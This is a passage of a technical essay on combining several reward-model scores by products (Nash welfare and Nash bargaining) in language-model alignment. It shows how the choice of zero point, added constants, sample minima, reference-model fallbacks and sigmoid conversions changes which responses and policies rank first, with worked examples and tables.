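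A larger constant makes the offsets matter less, but only because it makes the product behave like a sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers' theorem rules out any better rule that meets their other conditions. A training penalty like the one Eisenstein and colleagues used would help more, because it keeps the offsets from drifting far apart. Zero utility would then lie roughly $c$ points below a middling response to any prompt.

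### A constant built into the reward

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, put an added constant into the definition of the reward and state openly what it does. They consider several parties, each an individual or a group of stakeholders, who compare responses and have to share one model. Party $m$'s reward is

$$R_m(x,y) = \theta_m^\top \phi(x,y) + C_0.$$

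Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response, such as the values a pretrained language model computes just before its output layer. The vector $\theta_m$ contains the weights that party $m$ gives to these numbers. Zhong and colleagues assume that $\phi$ is never longer than $L$ and $\theta_m$ never longer than $B$. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so $\theta_m^\top\phi$ always lies between $-BL$ and $BL$. They choose $C_0 > BL$, which makes every reward at least $C_0 - BL$ and therefore positive. This holds for every possible response, so a low score that nobody sampled can't spoil the product. (An earlier version of the paper instead subtracted each party's lowest reward for the prompt.)

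Zhong and colleagues point out that the constant $C_0$ cancels from every comparison, but that different values may lead to different best policies. They also note that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen.

The objective is the Nash welfare of a policy, which is the geometric mean of the parties' values. A party's value is its average reward over prompts and responses. Averaging before multiplying has the advantage that the offsets for individual prompts combine into one number per party, so the zero can't vary from prompt to prompt.

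The constant $C_0$ is still arbitrary, and using the same one for every party does not put their scores on a common zero. Comparisons depend only on differences between feature vectors, so adding the same vector $v$ to every $\phi(x,y)$ changes no prediction. However, it shifts party $m$'s scores by $\theta_m^\top v$, which can differ from party to party.

### What the guarantees cover

The algorithm first estimates all the $\theta_m$ together, assuming that the parties' tastes vary along only $r$ underlying dimensions, far fewer than the $d$ numbers in $\phi$. It also constructs a confidence region around each estimate. It then rates every policy by the lowest Nash welfare that any parameters in those regions would give it, and picks the policy with the highest rating. This pessimism guards against policies that look good only because there is little data about them.

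The main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, and $C^*$ gets smaller as those comparisons better cover the responses the best policy would give. Four times as much data halves the bound. Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $\sqrt{r/n}$, so no method could make the shortfall shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case.

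The best policy and the shortfall in this theorem both depend on $C_0$. Collecting more comparisons brings the learned policy closer to the best one for the chosen $C_0$, but can't show that this value was a poor choice. Only the estimates of $\theta_m$ are unaffected by $C_0$. In a simulation, estimating the parties' parameters together reduced the error from 0.622 to 0.399 when each party supplied at least 150 comparisons, and from 0.225 to 0.119 when each supplied at least 3,000. These reductions would be the same for any $C_0$.

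$C_0$ also affects how strong the guarantee is. One step of the proof converts errors in the parties' values into an error in their geometric mean, and multiplies them by the ratio of the highest possible value to the lowest. With rewards between $C_0 - BL$ and $C_0 + BL$, that ratio can be as large as

$$\frac{C_0 + BL}{C_0 - BL},$$

the same expression that measured how much more a point counts at the bottom of the range. So the bound is loosest when the product comes closest to giving each party a veto. It is tightest when $C_0$ is so large that the product is nearly a sum.

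A second theorem concerns Pareto efficiency. For any $C_0$ above $BL$, the policy with the highest Nash welfare is Pareto efficient, so the constant only affects which efficient policy is selected. The learned policy is efficient up to a tolerance $\tau$, meaning that no other policy leaves every party at least as well off and raises one party's value by a fraction $\tau$ or more. Because these values include $C_0$, the same $\tau$ is a much weaker guarantee when the constant is large. A 5% gain is half a point for a party whose value is 10, but five points for one whose value is 100.

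### How much the constant changed in one simulation

The simulation has 24 parties in three equal groups, and three prompts with nine possible responses each. A policy picks one response per prompt, so there are 729 policies. Each group has a favourite response, and Group 1 likes its own slightly more than the others like theirs. Zhong and colleagues set $C_0$ to 8.5, and $BL$ is about 4.75.

They don't report results for other constants, but the features they list are enough to calculate which policy would have the highest Nash welfare. The figures below ignore the small random differences between parties in the same group, and the scores leave out $C_0$.

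| $C_0$ | Best policy | Average scores of Groups 1, 2 and 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 to 17.9 | Each group's favourite on one prompt | 0.83, 0.75, 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 17.9 to 37.9 | Group 1's favourite on two prompts, Group 3's on one | 2.08, −0.42, 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Above 37.9 | Group 1's favourite on every prompt | 3.33, −0.42, −0.58 | 0.78 |

All three rows are consistent with the same comparisons. The last policy also maximises the plain sum. The constant 8.5 is well inside the first range, so the published results don't depend on its exact size. But a researcher who had picked 40 as a safe round number would have got a policy under which Groups 2 and 3 each lose about 1.2 points, while the mean rises by 0.06.

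Zhong and colleagues recommend Nash welfare partly for its scale invariance, which they say prevents parties with larger utilities from dominating. Multiplying a party's whole reward, including $C_0$, by a positive constant doesn't change the result. But the parties are likely to differ in the length of $\theta_m$, for instance because one party's annotators choose more consistently. Doubling $\theta_m$ doubles the score but not $C_0$, so the result can change. When $C_0$ is large, a party with a longer $\theta_m$ has more influence, just as it would in a sum. The simulation doesn't test this, because all the parties' weight vectors have nearly the same length.

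### Why a constant of 1 brings back the unit

The problem with scale is a general one. For any positive $a$,

$$a\,r + c = a\Big(r + \frac{c}{a}\Big).$$

Multiplying a model's scores by $a$ before adding the constant $c$ turns a score $s$ into $as + c = a(s + c/a)$. The factor $a$ outside the brackets doesn't affect a ranking by product, so doubling a model's scores has the same effect on the ranking as halving its constant. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the developer also multiplies $c$ by $a$. A conventional constant such as 1 isn't tied to the scale of the scores. If a developer retrains a reward model on more consistent labels and its scores double, a score of −0.8 becomes −1.6, and adding 1 no longer makes it positive.

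Very small constants cause the same difficulty where rewards can be zero. Fan and colleagues work with rewards that have a natural zero: a simulated taxi earns 30 points for each passenger it delivers, and another agent earns 10 for each resource it collects. Although they describe their objective as the geometric mean, in their experiments they maximise

$$\sum_i \ln(R_i + \lambda),$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward for user $i$ and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm defined when a total is zero. Since $\lambda$ doesn't help with negative totals, they consider only policies whose totals are all nonnegative. The taxi environment makes that a real restriction, because an illegal pick-up or drop-off costs 10 points for every user, and a taxi that makes one before its first delivery has negative totals for everyone.

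The smoothing term usefully breaks the tie between totals of (0, 100) and (0, 0) in favour of the first. But adding it sacrifices scale invariance, as we would expect from Weymark and Tsui's result about zeros.

The claim that the relative scales of the rewards don't need tuning is not strictly true once there is a smoothing term. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02, and one policy makes no deliveries for the first user and 100 for the second, while another makes one for each. If each delivery is worth 1 point, the products are 2.0 and 1.04, so the first policy has the higher product. If the first user's deliveries are worth 30 points each instead, the first policy's product is still 2.0, but the second policy's rises to 30.6, which reverses the ranking.

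Even with a constant added, scaling up one reward can leave an agent's behavior almost unchanged if the rewards are much larger than the constant. Fan and colleagues raised the reward for one resource, swords, from 10 to 50. The agent trained on their objective kept collecting roughly the same mix, whereas an agent trained on a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems. They counted resources over 10,000 steps, so the totals were probably far larger than the constant $\lambda$, whose value they don't report. Reward model scores aren't much larger than the constant, because they are often only a few points from zero and the constant must be at least the absolute value of the most negative score.

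### Economists' experience with log(1 + Y)

Economists have run into the same problem with outcomes such as earnings, which can be zero. Many of them analyse $\log(1+Y)$, or a similar function, and interpret the effect of a treatment as a percentage. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if the treatment changes the share of people whose outcome is zero, a change of unit can give the average effect any size at all. A rise from zero to a positive amount has no percentage, so the unit determines how heavily it counts. They also note that switching to a different constant doesn't help, because

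$$\log(1 + aY) = \log a + \log\Big(\frac1a + Y\Big).$$

They reanalysed ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is defined at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values. Multiplying the outcome by 100, as in converting dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100% in five of the ten. In one of these five, the treatment raised the share of nonzero outcomes by 5.5 percentage points, and rescaling raised the estimate from 0.20 to 0.45. Their approximation predicts an increase of 0.055 × ln 100, or about 0.25, which is almost exactly the actual increase.

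The result also applies to policies, because comparing two policies by their average $\sum_i \ln(R_i + \lambda)$ is the same calculation with the choice of policy as the treatment. Suppose the share of episodes that leave a user with nothing is 5 percentage points higher under one policy than under the other. Dividing a small $\lambda$ by 100 then shifts the comparison against that policy by about 0.23, which is as much as if the other policy gave the user 26% more reward in every episode. A developer who thinks of $\lambda$ as a numerical detail could easily reverse the ranking by changing it.

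A floor, which replaces every score below some small $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$, is more drastic than adding a constant. If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, lowering one score from 1 to the floor subtracts 13.8 from the log of the product, while raising another from 1 to 10 adds only 2.3. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how many scores are at the floor. A floor also treats −1 and −9 as equally bad. If a reward model's arbitrary offset puts all its scores for a prompt below zero, that model has no influence on the ranking for that prompt.

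Chen and Roth suggest that researchers who care more about gains at low values decide explicitly how much a change from 0 to 1 is worth compared with a percentage change at higher values. A developer could choose $c$ similarly. If a point gained at a score of −3 should count three times as much as a point gained at 3, then $(c+3)/(c-3) = 3$, which gives $c = 6$. This is better than picking a round number, but it only makes sense if a score of −3 represents the same quality on every prompt.

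## Can the zero be taken from the data or from a reference model?

A single constant can't put zero at the same quality on every prompt, because a reward model's offset varies between prompts. A developer can instead estimate a separate zero for each prompt and each reward model. One candidate is the lowest score of any response to the prompt. Another is the average score of the reference policy's responses.

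### Subtracting the lowest score

Let $Y$ be the set of responses that the developer considers for a prompt. The utility of a response is then its lead over the lowest-scoring response in the set:

$$u_i(y) = r_i(y) - \min_{y' \in Y} r_i(y').$$

If every score from model $i$ changes from $r_i$ to $a_i + b_i r_i$, with $b_i > 0$, the new utility is

$$a_i + b_i r_i(y) - \min_{y' \in Y}\big(a_i + b_i r_i(y')\big) = b_i\,u_i(y).$$

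The shift cancels, even if it differs from prompt to prompt, and the factor $b_i$ doesn't change the order of the products, so the ranking depends on neither the zero nor the unit.

The March 2024 version of Zhong and colleagues' paper used this rule, but they later switched to a fixed constant. Their opening example has two groups of equal size and three answers. The first group's rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and $1-\varepsilon$ for C, while the second group's are 0 for A, 1 for B and $1-\varepsilon$ for C. Each group's minimum is 0, so A and B both have a product of 0, and the compromise C wins with $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.99$, C gives each group only 0.01 but still beats A, which gives one group 1 and the other 0.

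A response that scores lowest on any one model gets a product of zero, whatever its other scores. If there are two responses and the models disagree about which is better, each comes last on at least one model, so they tie at zero. With eight responses and five reward models whose rankings are unrelated, about half of the responses get a product of zero.

This is a particular problem when a model's scores barely differ. Counted win rates have the same problem, because they also ignore units and so treat a spread of 0.2 points the same as one of 20. If a model gives every response the same score, every product is zero, and the developer has to leave that model out for that prompt.

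The rule also violates independence, because adding a response that lowers one of the minima can reverse the order of two other responses. By the earlier impossibility result, any rule with both invariances must allow reversals like this unless the zero comes from outside the set.

### When the worst outcome is a good zero

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume that one distinguished alternative, the origin, is among the worst states for everyone in society. They list criteria for a reasonable social ranking and prove that a product of utilities measured from this origin satisfies them.

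For reward models, the origin would have to be a response that is among the worst on every quality. A refusal would not qualify, because it is unhelpful but harmless. An abusive reply that ignores the question comes closer. If such a response existed, the developer could score the same text for every batch, and adding candidates would never change the zero.

*Relative Nash welfarism* (Sprumont, 2017) sets each person's utility to zero at their own worst alternative, so it doesn't need a shared worst outcome. It ranks lotteries, which are random choices among alternatives, by the product of these utilities. A policy is a lottery over responses and its utility for each person is an average, so the rule multiplies averages rather than averaging the products for each response.

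Sprumont shows that the rule is characterised by weak Pareto, anonymity and Independence of Harmless Expansions. Under the third condition, the ranking of two lotteries doesn't change when someone adds an alternative that every person considers at least as good as their original worst. For reward models, this means a new response may affect the ranking of the others only if at least one model scores it below all of them. This condition is much weaker than full independence, but it is enough to show that only gains above the worst outcome matter. Two sets of options can be merged without lowering anyone's worst utility, so lotteries with the same gains must be ranked the same way in both. Arbitrary units and anonymity then lead to the product, as in the earlier theorem.

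Sprumont (2018) later uses a similar condition for choices under uncertainty, where people can also hold different beliefs. He recommends the resulting rules when a person's best relevant outcome is hard to identify. However, the rules require an identifiable worst outcome, which language models don't have.

A reversed version of Sprumont's theorem covers the case where only the best outcome is known. It comes from reversing everyone's preferences, applying the theorem, and reversing the resulting ranking. The rule measures each response's shortfall from the best score on each model and prefers the smallest product of shortfalls. It does not reward balance at all, because a response with the best score on one model wins however bad its other score is. If the best score on both models is 5, a response with scores (5, −5) has shortfalls of 0 and 10, so its product is 0 and it beats (4, 4),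 whose product is 1.

### The lowest score in a sample keeps falling

Zhong and colleagues describe their minimum as easy to compute, because finding it is a standard problem in reinforcement learning. It is easy in their simulation, which has nine possible responses, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses that are 100 tokens long. A developer could train a model to search for the lowest score, but it would probably find strings unlike anything that labellers have compared, and the reward model's scores for such strings mean very little.

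The practical substitute is the lowest score in a sample, and that depends on the sample's size. For $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$, the expected minimum is

$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\big[1-\Phi(z)\big]^{n-1}\,dz.$$

If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of $n$ samples lies on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean for 8 samples, 2.34 for 64 and 3.24 for 1,000. This distance grows without limit as $n$ increases. Drawing more samples therefore makes the product behave more like a sum, as raising the constant in the previous section does.

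Take response A with scores of (0.5, 0.5) and response B with scores of (2.2, −0.6), in standard deviations from each model's mean. If the minima take their expected values, the products are:

| Samples | Expected minimum | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.42 | **3.7** | 3.0 |
| 64 | −2.34 | **8.1** | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 14.0 | **14.4** |

A developer with a larger sampling budget would pick B instead of A, even though neither response has changed. Two batches of 8 samples for the same prompt can also easily have quite different zeros by chance, because the minimum of 8 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.6.

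Real scores may have a longer lower tail than a normal distribution. Suppose one response in 200 is so harmful that it scores 20 points below the usual minimum for harmlessness. A batch of 8 contains such a response 4% of the time, a batch of 64 does so 27% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 almost always does. If the other responses' gains would otherwise run from 1 to 5, its presence raises them to between 21 and 25. The most harmless of them then has only 1.2 times the utility of the least harmless, instead of five times. One very harmful response therefore makes harmlessness matter less in comparisons among the others, which is the opposite of what most developers would want.

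A steadier alternative is to set the zero point $k$ standard deviations below the sample mean. This keeps the two invariances because the mean and standard deviation change along with the scores, and neither estimate drifts as the sample grows. But $k$ is a free choice that replaces the added constant, and some responses will still fall below zero, about one in 740 on each model if $k = 3$ and the scores are normally distributed.

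Using the minimum as the zero also makes learning harder. The error bound in Zhong and colleagues' March 2024 version is proportional to $C^*/\sqrt{n}$, where $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient and $n$ is the sample size. For a plain sum, $C^*$ depends only on the best policy's responses. When the zero is the minimum, the data must also cover each party's worst responses, because an error in their scores moves the zero. Labellers would therefore have to spend time comparing terrible answers with one another. If $C^*$ is three times as large, the same guarantee needs about nine times as much data.

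### Dividing by the lowest score

Park and colleagues remark that Zhong and colleagues considered maximising the product of $r_i - \min r_i$, and that this allows translation independence. Both points are correct for the March 2024 version of Zhong and colleagues' work. The algorithm subtracts the minimum separately for each prompt, then averages the products over prompts.

Park and colleagues add that one could extend their log-mean-exp rule by replacing $r_i$ with $r_i/\min r_i$. This fails when the minimum is negative, which their setup allows because it only requires rewards to lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. For example, dividing scores of −3, −1 and 2 by their minimum gives 1, 0.33 and −0.67, so the worst response gets the highest value.

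Dividing scores by their minimum, if it is positive, preserves their order and removes their unit, but the results still depend on the arbitrary zero. For example, scores of 2 and 5 become 1 and 2.5, whereas scores of 12 and 15, which give the same prediction because they also differ by 3, become 1 and 1.25.

The suggestion does make sense for exponentiated scores, because

$$\frac{e^{r_i(y)}}{\min_{y'} e^{r_i(y')}} = e^{\,r_i(y)-\min_{y'} r_i(y')}.$$

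Dividing each strength by the smallest strength is the same as subtracting the lowest score from every score. With that change, adding a different constant to each reward model's scores would not affect the result of Park and colleagues' rule, but the result would still depend on the units and on which responses are in the set.

### Nash's answer was a fallback

Zhong and colleagues describe the zero as the worst outcome or as the least utility that a person will accept. These can be far apart, since a useless answer may score well above the worst possible string and still be unacceptable. Bargaining theory instead sets the zero at the disagreement point, the fallback if the parties reach no agreement.

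*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes this fallback as the status quo or default option. If party $i$ gets $d_i$ there, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises

$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

among the outcomes that leave everyone better off than the fallback. John Nash showed in 1950 that, for two parties, only this solution meets four conditions:

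- Efficiency: no feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties changes neither the feasible utilities nor the fallback, both gain equally.
- Invariance: changing the zero or unit of one party's utilities, and of its fallback along with them, doesn't change the chosen outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the choice, provided that the fallback stays the same.

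The theory assumes that the set of feasible utilities is convex, meaning that any average of two feasible points is also feasible. Single responses don't satisfy this, but policies do, because a policy can choose at random between two others. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Find the outcome with the highest product of gains. By invariance, we can shift and rescale the utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and this outcome is (1, 1).
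2. No feasible point can now have coordinates that sum to more than 2. If one did, mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1.
3. Consider a larger, symmetric set that contains the feasible set and (1, 1), but no point whose coordinates sum to more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the parties to choose (1, 1) from it.
4. Shrink this set back to the original one. Only unchosen options disappear, so the choice is still (1, 1).

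The formula multiplies gains, so the scores' zeros and units don't matter. Subtracting the minimum score has the same effect, but it violates the last condition because removing the worst response moves the zero.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has both invariances too, like the product. It gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the two on a pie split between two agents, where one values its share $x$ at $x$ and the other values the rest at $\sqrt{1-x}$. If both get nothing when they disagree, the Nash product is highest at $x = 0.667$, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is $x = 0.618$.

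The fallback can matter much more than the choice between those solutions. Suppose the second agent could get a quarter of the pie, which it values at 0.5, without an agreement. The product becomes $x(\sqrt{1-x}-0.5)$, which is highest at $x = 0.41$, so the second agent's share rises from 33% to 59%. The same work notes that designers have to specify the fallback but usually leave it implicit.

Convexity also gives each party a guarantee. Let $g_i^*$ be party $i$'s gain under the Nash solution and $g_i$ its gain under any other feasible outcome. Moving slightly from the solution towards that outcome can't raise the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so

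$$\sum_i \frac{g_i - g_i^*}{g_i^*} \le 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i \frac{g_i}{g_i^*} \le n.$$

If no $g_i$ is negative, each $g_i^*$ is at least $g_i/n$. Every party therefore gets at least $1/n$ of the largest gain it could have without pushing another party below the fallback. Zhong and colleagues cite this guarantee as an advantage of their method (under extra convexity assumptions), but it can be too weak to be useful when the minimum score is the zero. With two parties, if the worst string scores −20 and the best response scores 5, half of the largest gain only raises the score to −7.5. When ordinary responses score between −3 and 5, nearly any policy meets that guarantee.

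### The starting model as the fallback

The obvious fallback for fine-tuning is the model that the developer already has. The gain on each reward model is then

$$g_i(x,y) = r_i(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r_i(x,y')\big].$$

Zhong and colleagues mention the reward under a reference policy as an alternative to the minimum. This average is much easier to estimate. With 64 samples, its standard error is 0.125 standard deviations of the reward, while the sample minimum varies by about 0.45 standard deviations and its expected value falls as more samples are drawn. With the reference reward as the zero, the ranking of two candidates also doesn't depend on which other candidates the developer considers.

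The subtraction has to come before the scores are combined. Park and colleagues' algorithm also subtracts the reference policy's reward, but only after combining the scores. This removes one constant from the total, so it can't give each reward model its own zero.

Gains over an average are often negative, which brings back the problem that two negatives have a positive product. For two reward models, the average product of these gains over the reference policy's responses to a prompt is the covariance of their scores. Training on the raw product would therefore encourage the scores to rise or fall together, with no preference for rising.

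The developer must therefore compare only responses whose gains are all positive, and these can be scarce. If the scores of two models are independent and symmetric around the reference average, one response in four scores above both averages, and 10% of batches of eight contain no such response. With five independent models, 78% of batches of eight contain no response above all five averages. Such responses are even scarcer when objectives conflict. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of −0.5, one response in six is above both averages, and 23% of batches of eight contain none.

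*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states that bargaining theory needs some feasible outcome to be at least as good as the fallback for every party. The set of all policies always meets this condition because the developer can keep the starting model, but a batch of responses may not. This is a good reason to multiply average gains, as Nash's theory does, rather than the gains of individual responses.

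Even then, it may be impossible to improve the average score under every reward model at once. Suppose two reward models score the only possible responses (9, 1) and (1, 9), and the starting model gives each response half the time. Its averages are (5, 5), and any other mixture raises one average and lowers the other. Every policy that lowers neither average therefore has a product of zero. This may well happen when the starting model has already been trained extensively on the same rewards, since that training will have already made many of the improvements that raise every score.

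Training on the product has another problem at the very beginning. Let $g_i$ now be the current policy's average gain on model $i$. The gradient of the product is

$$\nabla \prod_i g_i = \sum_i \Big(\prod_{j\neq i} g_j\Big)\nabla g_i.$$

At the starting model every gain is zero, so with two or more reward models the gradient of their product is also zero and training cannot start. The logarithm of the product is undefined there. A developer would first have to train on something else, such as a sum, until every average gain was positive. The direction of that first stage would influence where training on the product began.

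### Nobody agreed to the starting model

In real bargaining, the fallback matters because any party can refuse a deal and get the fallback instead. Here the fallback is the starting model, which is whatever model the developer happened to have. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models can't refuse a deal, and even if they stand for groups of users, those groups usually can't insist that the developer ship the starting model.

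The reference model's training history can change which response wins. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned their policy on the preferred helpfulness responses. Suppose a similar step raises a model's average helpfulness score from 2 to 4 and leaves its average harmlessness score at 0. Response A scores 6 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, while response B scores 5 and 5.5. If the original model's averages are used as the zeros, B wins with a product of 16.5 to A's 12. A wins by 6 to 5.5 if the fine-tuned model's averages are used instead. Improving helpfulness before setting the zeros makes further helpfulness count for more, in line with Moulin's remark that raising one's own zero always benefits oneself under a product.

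A developer may instead want the neglected objective to catch up. They could then set the zero for each reward model at the lowest acceptable quality, but that would require individual responses labeled as acceptable or unacceptable.

### What recent bargaining methods use as the fallback

Some recent methods bargain over updates to the model's parameters, so they don't need to choose a fallback for responses. Navon and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 for training one network on several tasks, and *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes it. The tasks are the parties, the options are all updates up to a fixed length, and the fallback is no update, which is a natural zero because it leaves every objective unchanged.

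*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a version for language models with several rewards. It computes a gradient $g_m$ for each reward using GRPO, then looks for positive weights $\alpha_m$ such that

$$\alpha_m\; g_m^\top \Delta = 1 \;\text{ for every } m, \qquad \Delta = \sum_m \alpha_m g_m.$$

These equations give the direction that maximises the product of the gains $g_m^\top\Delta$. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 10), the weights are 1 and 0.1, and the update is (1, 1). Adding the gradients would give (1, 10), which moves ten times as far in the direction of the reward with the larger scale.

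An offset that is the same for all responses to a prompt doesn't affect the expected gradient, and multiplying a reward by $b$ divides its weight by $b$. In principle, the method therefore doesn't depend on the offset or unit of any reward, and it doesn't need positive scores. In practice, it does depend on the unit, because the algorithm limits the weights to a fixed range and includes the KL penalty in each reward's gradient.

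The method also solves a different problem. Its fallback is the current model, so the zero moves with every step, and each update should raise every reward slightly if such an update exists. It never multiplies the scores of a response, so we can't use it to choose the best of several samples. Training with it also may not end at the policy with the largest product of gains over the starting model.

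Work outside language models uses other fallbacks. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats groups of people as the parties in a prediction problem and uses a baseline predictor as the disagreement point, much like using a starting model. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first finds a competitive equilibrium between several loss functions and uses the losses at that point as the disagreement levels. It defines its objective where all gains are positive but starts the bargaining phase at the equilibrium, where they are all zero. The logarithm therefore needs some safeguard at the first step.

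*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies Nash bargaining to the score from a single language model reward model. The parties are the sentences of a response, which share the credit for its score. The method replaces each sentence with variants, measures how the score changes, and estimates a vector that describes the sentence's influence. It then solves the same equations as above, with these vectors in place of gradients.

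They subtract no disagreement point. A sentence's utility is its alignment with the combined influence of all the sentences, and anything below a small positive number $\varepsilon$ is raised to $\varepsilon$. Since the influence estimates use only score differences, the arbitrary offset cancels. It returns when they divide the total, because sentence $i$ receives

$$\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R(x,y),$$

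where $R$ is the reward model's score for the whole response. If the offset makes that score negative, the sentence with the largest utility receives the largest penalty. In practice, Chen and colleagues apply the shares to the advantage used in training, which is the reward relative to what the model was expected to earn. That quantity has a usable zero, so a negative value does mean that the response did worse than expected.

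## How do the conversions compare on the same responses?

Suppose a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model score three responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, B gets 1.2 on both, and C gets −0.5 and 3. No response scores lower than another on both, so a reasonable rule could favour any of them.

The table below gives each response's product under several conversions, with the highest in bold. The last row adds a very poor response D to the batch, which scores −20 on both.

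| Conversion | A (4, −1) | B (1.2, 1.2) | C (−0.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, both temperatures 1 | **20.1** | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Add 2 to every score | 6.0 | **10.2** | 7.5 |
| Add 10 to every score | **126.0** | 125.4 | 123.5 |
| Add 20 for helpfulness, 1.5 for harmlessness | 12.0 | 57.2 | **87.8** |
| Sigmoid, both references at 0 | 0.264 | **0.591** | 0.360 |
| Sigmoid, both references at 5 | **0.00066** | 0.00048 | 0.00049 |
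| Sigmoid, references at −5 and 5 | 0.002 | 0.022 | **0.118** |
| Subtract the lowest score | 0 | **3.7** | 0 |
| Subtract the lowest score, with D in the batch | **456.0** | 449.4 | 448.5 |

The settings matter at least as much as the type of conversion. Any of the three responses can win with either added constants or sigmoids, depending on the settings. If the same constant $c$ is added to every score, A's product is $c^2 + 3c - 4$ and B's is $c^2 + 2.4c + 1.44$, so A overtakes B at $c = 5.44/0.6$, or about 9.07. If the sigmoids share a common reference, A overtakes B when that reference is about 3.95. Above those values, the product ranks A first, as the plain sum does.

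### No weighted sum ever favours B

Multiplying exponentiated scores ranks responses by a weighted sum of the original scores, with weights that depend on the temperatures. If $w$ is helpfulness's share of the weight, A's weighted score is $5w - 1$, C's is $3 - 3.5w$ and B's is always 1.2. A and C tie at $w = 0.47$, where both score 1.35. At any other weight, one of them scores higher than that, so B never ranks first.

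On a chart of the two scores, the straight line from A to C passes through (1.2, 1.49), directly above B. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) proves that, in general, a weighted sum is always highest somewhere on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the options. No set of weights can therefore select an option like B, which is Pareto-optimal but lies inside the hull. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example for an agent that must settle on one option.

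The limitation also appears in experiments. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) trained agents in a discrete environment with 11 sets of weights, and the agents that used the weighted sum had difficulty finding solutions in the non-convex parts of the front. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the rewards separate during training, found most of the solutions.

For policies, however, failing to choose B may not be a loss. A policy that gives A 38% of the time and C 62% of the time has average scores of 1.2 and 1.49, which is better than always giving B. A policy that always gives B therefore never has the highest product of averages, whichever constants the developer adds. With a constant of 2, the best mixture gives A 46% of the time and has a product of 11.3, compared with 10.2 for B. But like the lopsided policy in the first section, this mixture never gives anyone a balanced response.

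### One formula explains the winners

The log of the product is the sum of the logs of the converted scores. Its derivative with respect to one model's score is that model's marginal weight:

$$w_i(r_i) = \frac{d}{dr_i}\log u_i(r_i) = \begin{cases} 1/t_i & \text{for exponentials},\\ \sigma(b_i - r_i) & \text{for sigmoids with reference } b_i,\\ 1/(r_i + c_i) & \text{for added constants}.\end{cases}$$

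Raising score $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises the log of the product by about $w_i\varepsilon$. For a larger change, the log of the product changes by exactly the change in the score times the average of $w_i$ between the old score and the new one.

A scores 2.8 points higher than B on helpfulness and 2.2 lower on harmlessness, so B ranks above A only if harmlessness has more than 2.8/2.2 = 1.27 times the average weight of helpfulness over those ranges. C scores 1.7 points lower than B on helpfulness and 1.8 higher on harmlessness, so B ranks above C only if helpfulness has more than 1.8/1.7 = 1.06 times the average weight of harmlessness.

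Fixed weights can't meet both conditions, because each property would have to outweigh the other. Both conditions can hold if a property's weight falls as its score rises.

| Conversion | Harmlessness weight ÷ helpfulness weight, between B and A (B leads above 1.27) | Helpfulness weight ÷ harmlessness weight, between B and C (B leads above 1.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, both temperatures 1 | 1 | 1 |
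| Add 2 to every score | 2.35 | 1.80 |
| Add 10 to every score | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| Add 20 and 1.5 | 17.3 | 0.17 |
| Sigmoid, both references at 0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Sigmoid, both references at 5 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Sigmoid, references at −5 and 5 | about 1,460 | 0.006 |

The sigmoid with references at 0 favours balance most strongly. Raising the constant to 10 or the references to 5 brings the ratios close to 1, as in a plain sum. Unequal constants or references give one model most of the weight everywhere, so C ranks first because of its harmlessness score.

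Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast in the responses their methods selected. One reward was often much higher than the other under the weighted sum of raw scores, whereas the two were often similar under the sum of log-sigmoids. This held for trained models and for the best of 191 samples.

### The weights imply trade-offs that nobody chose

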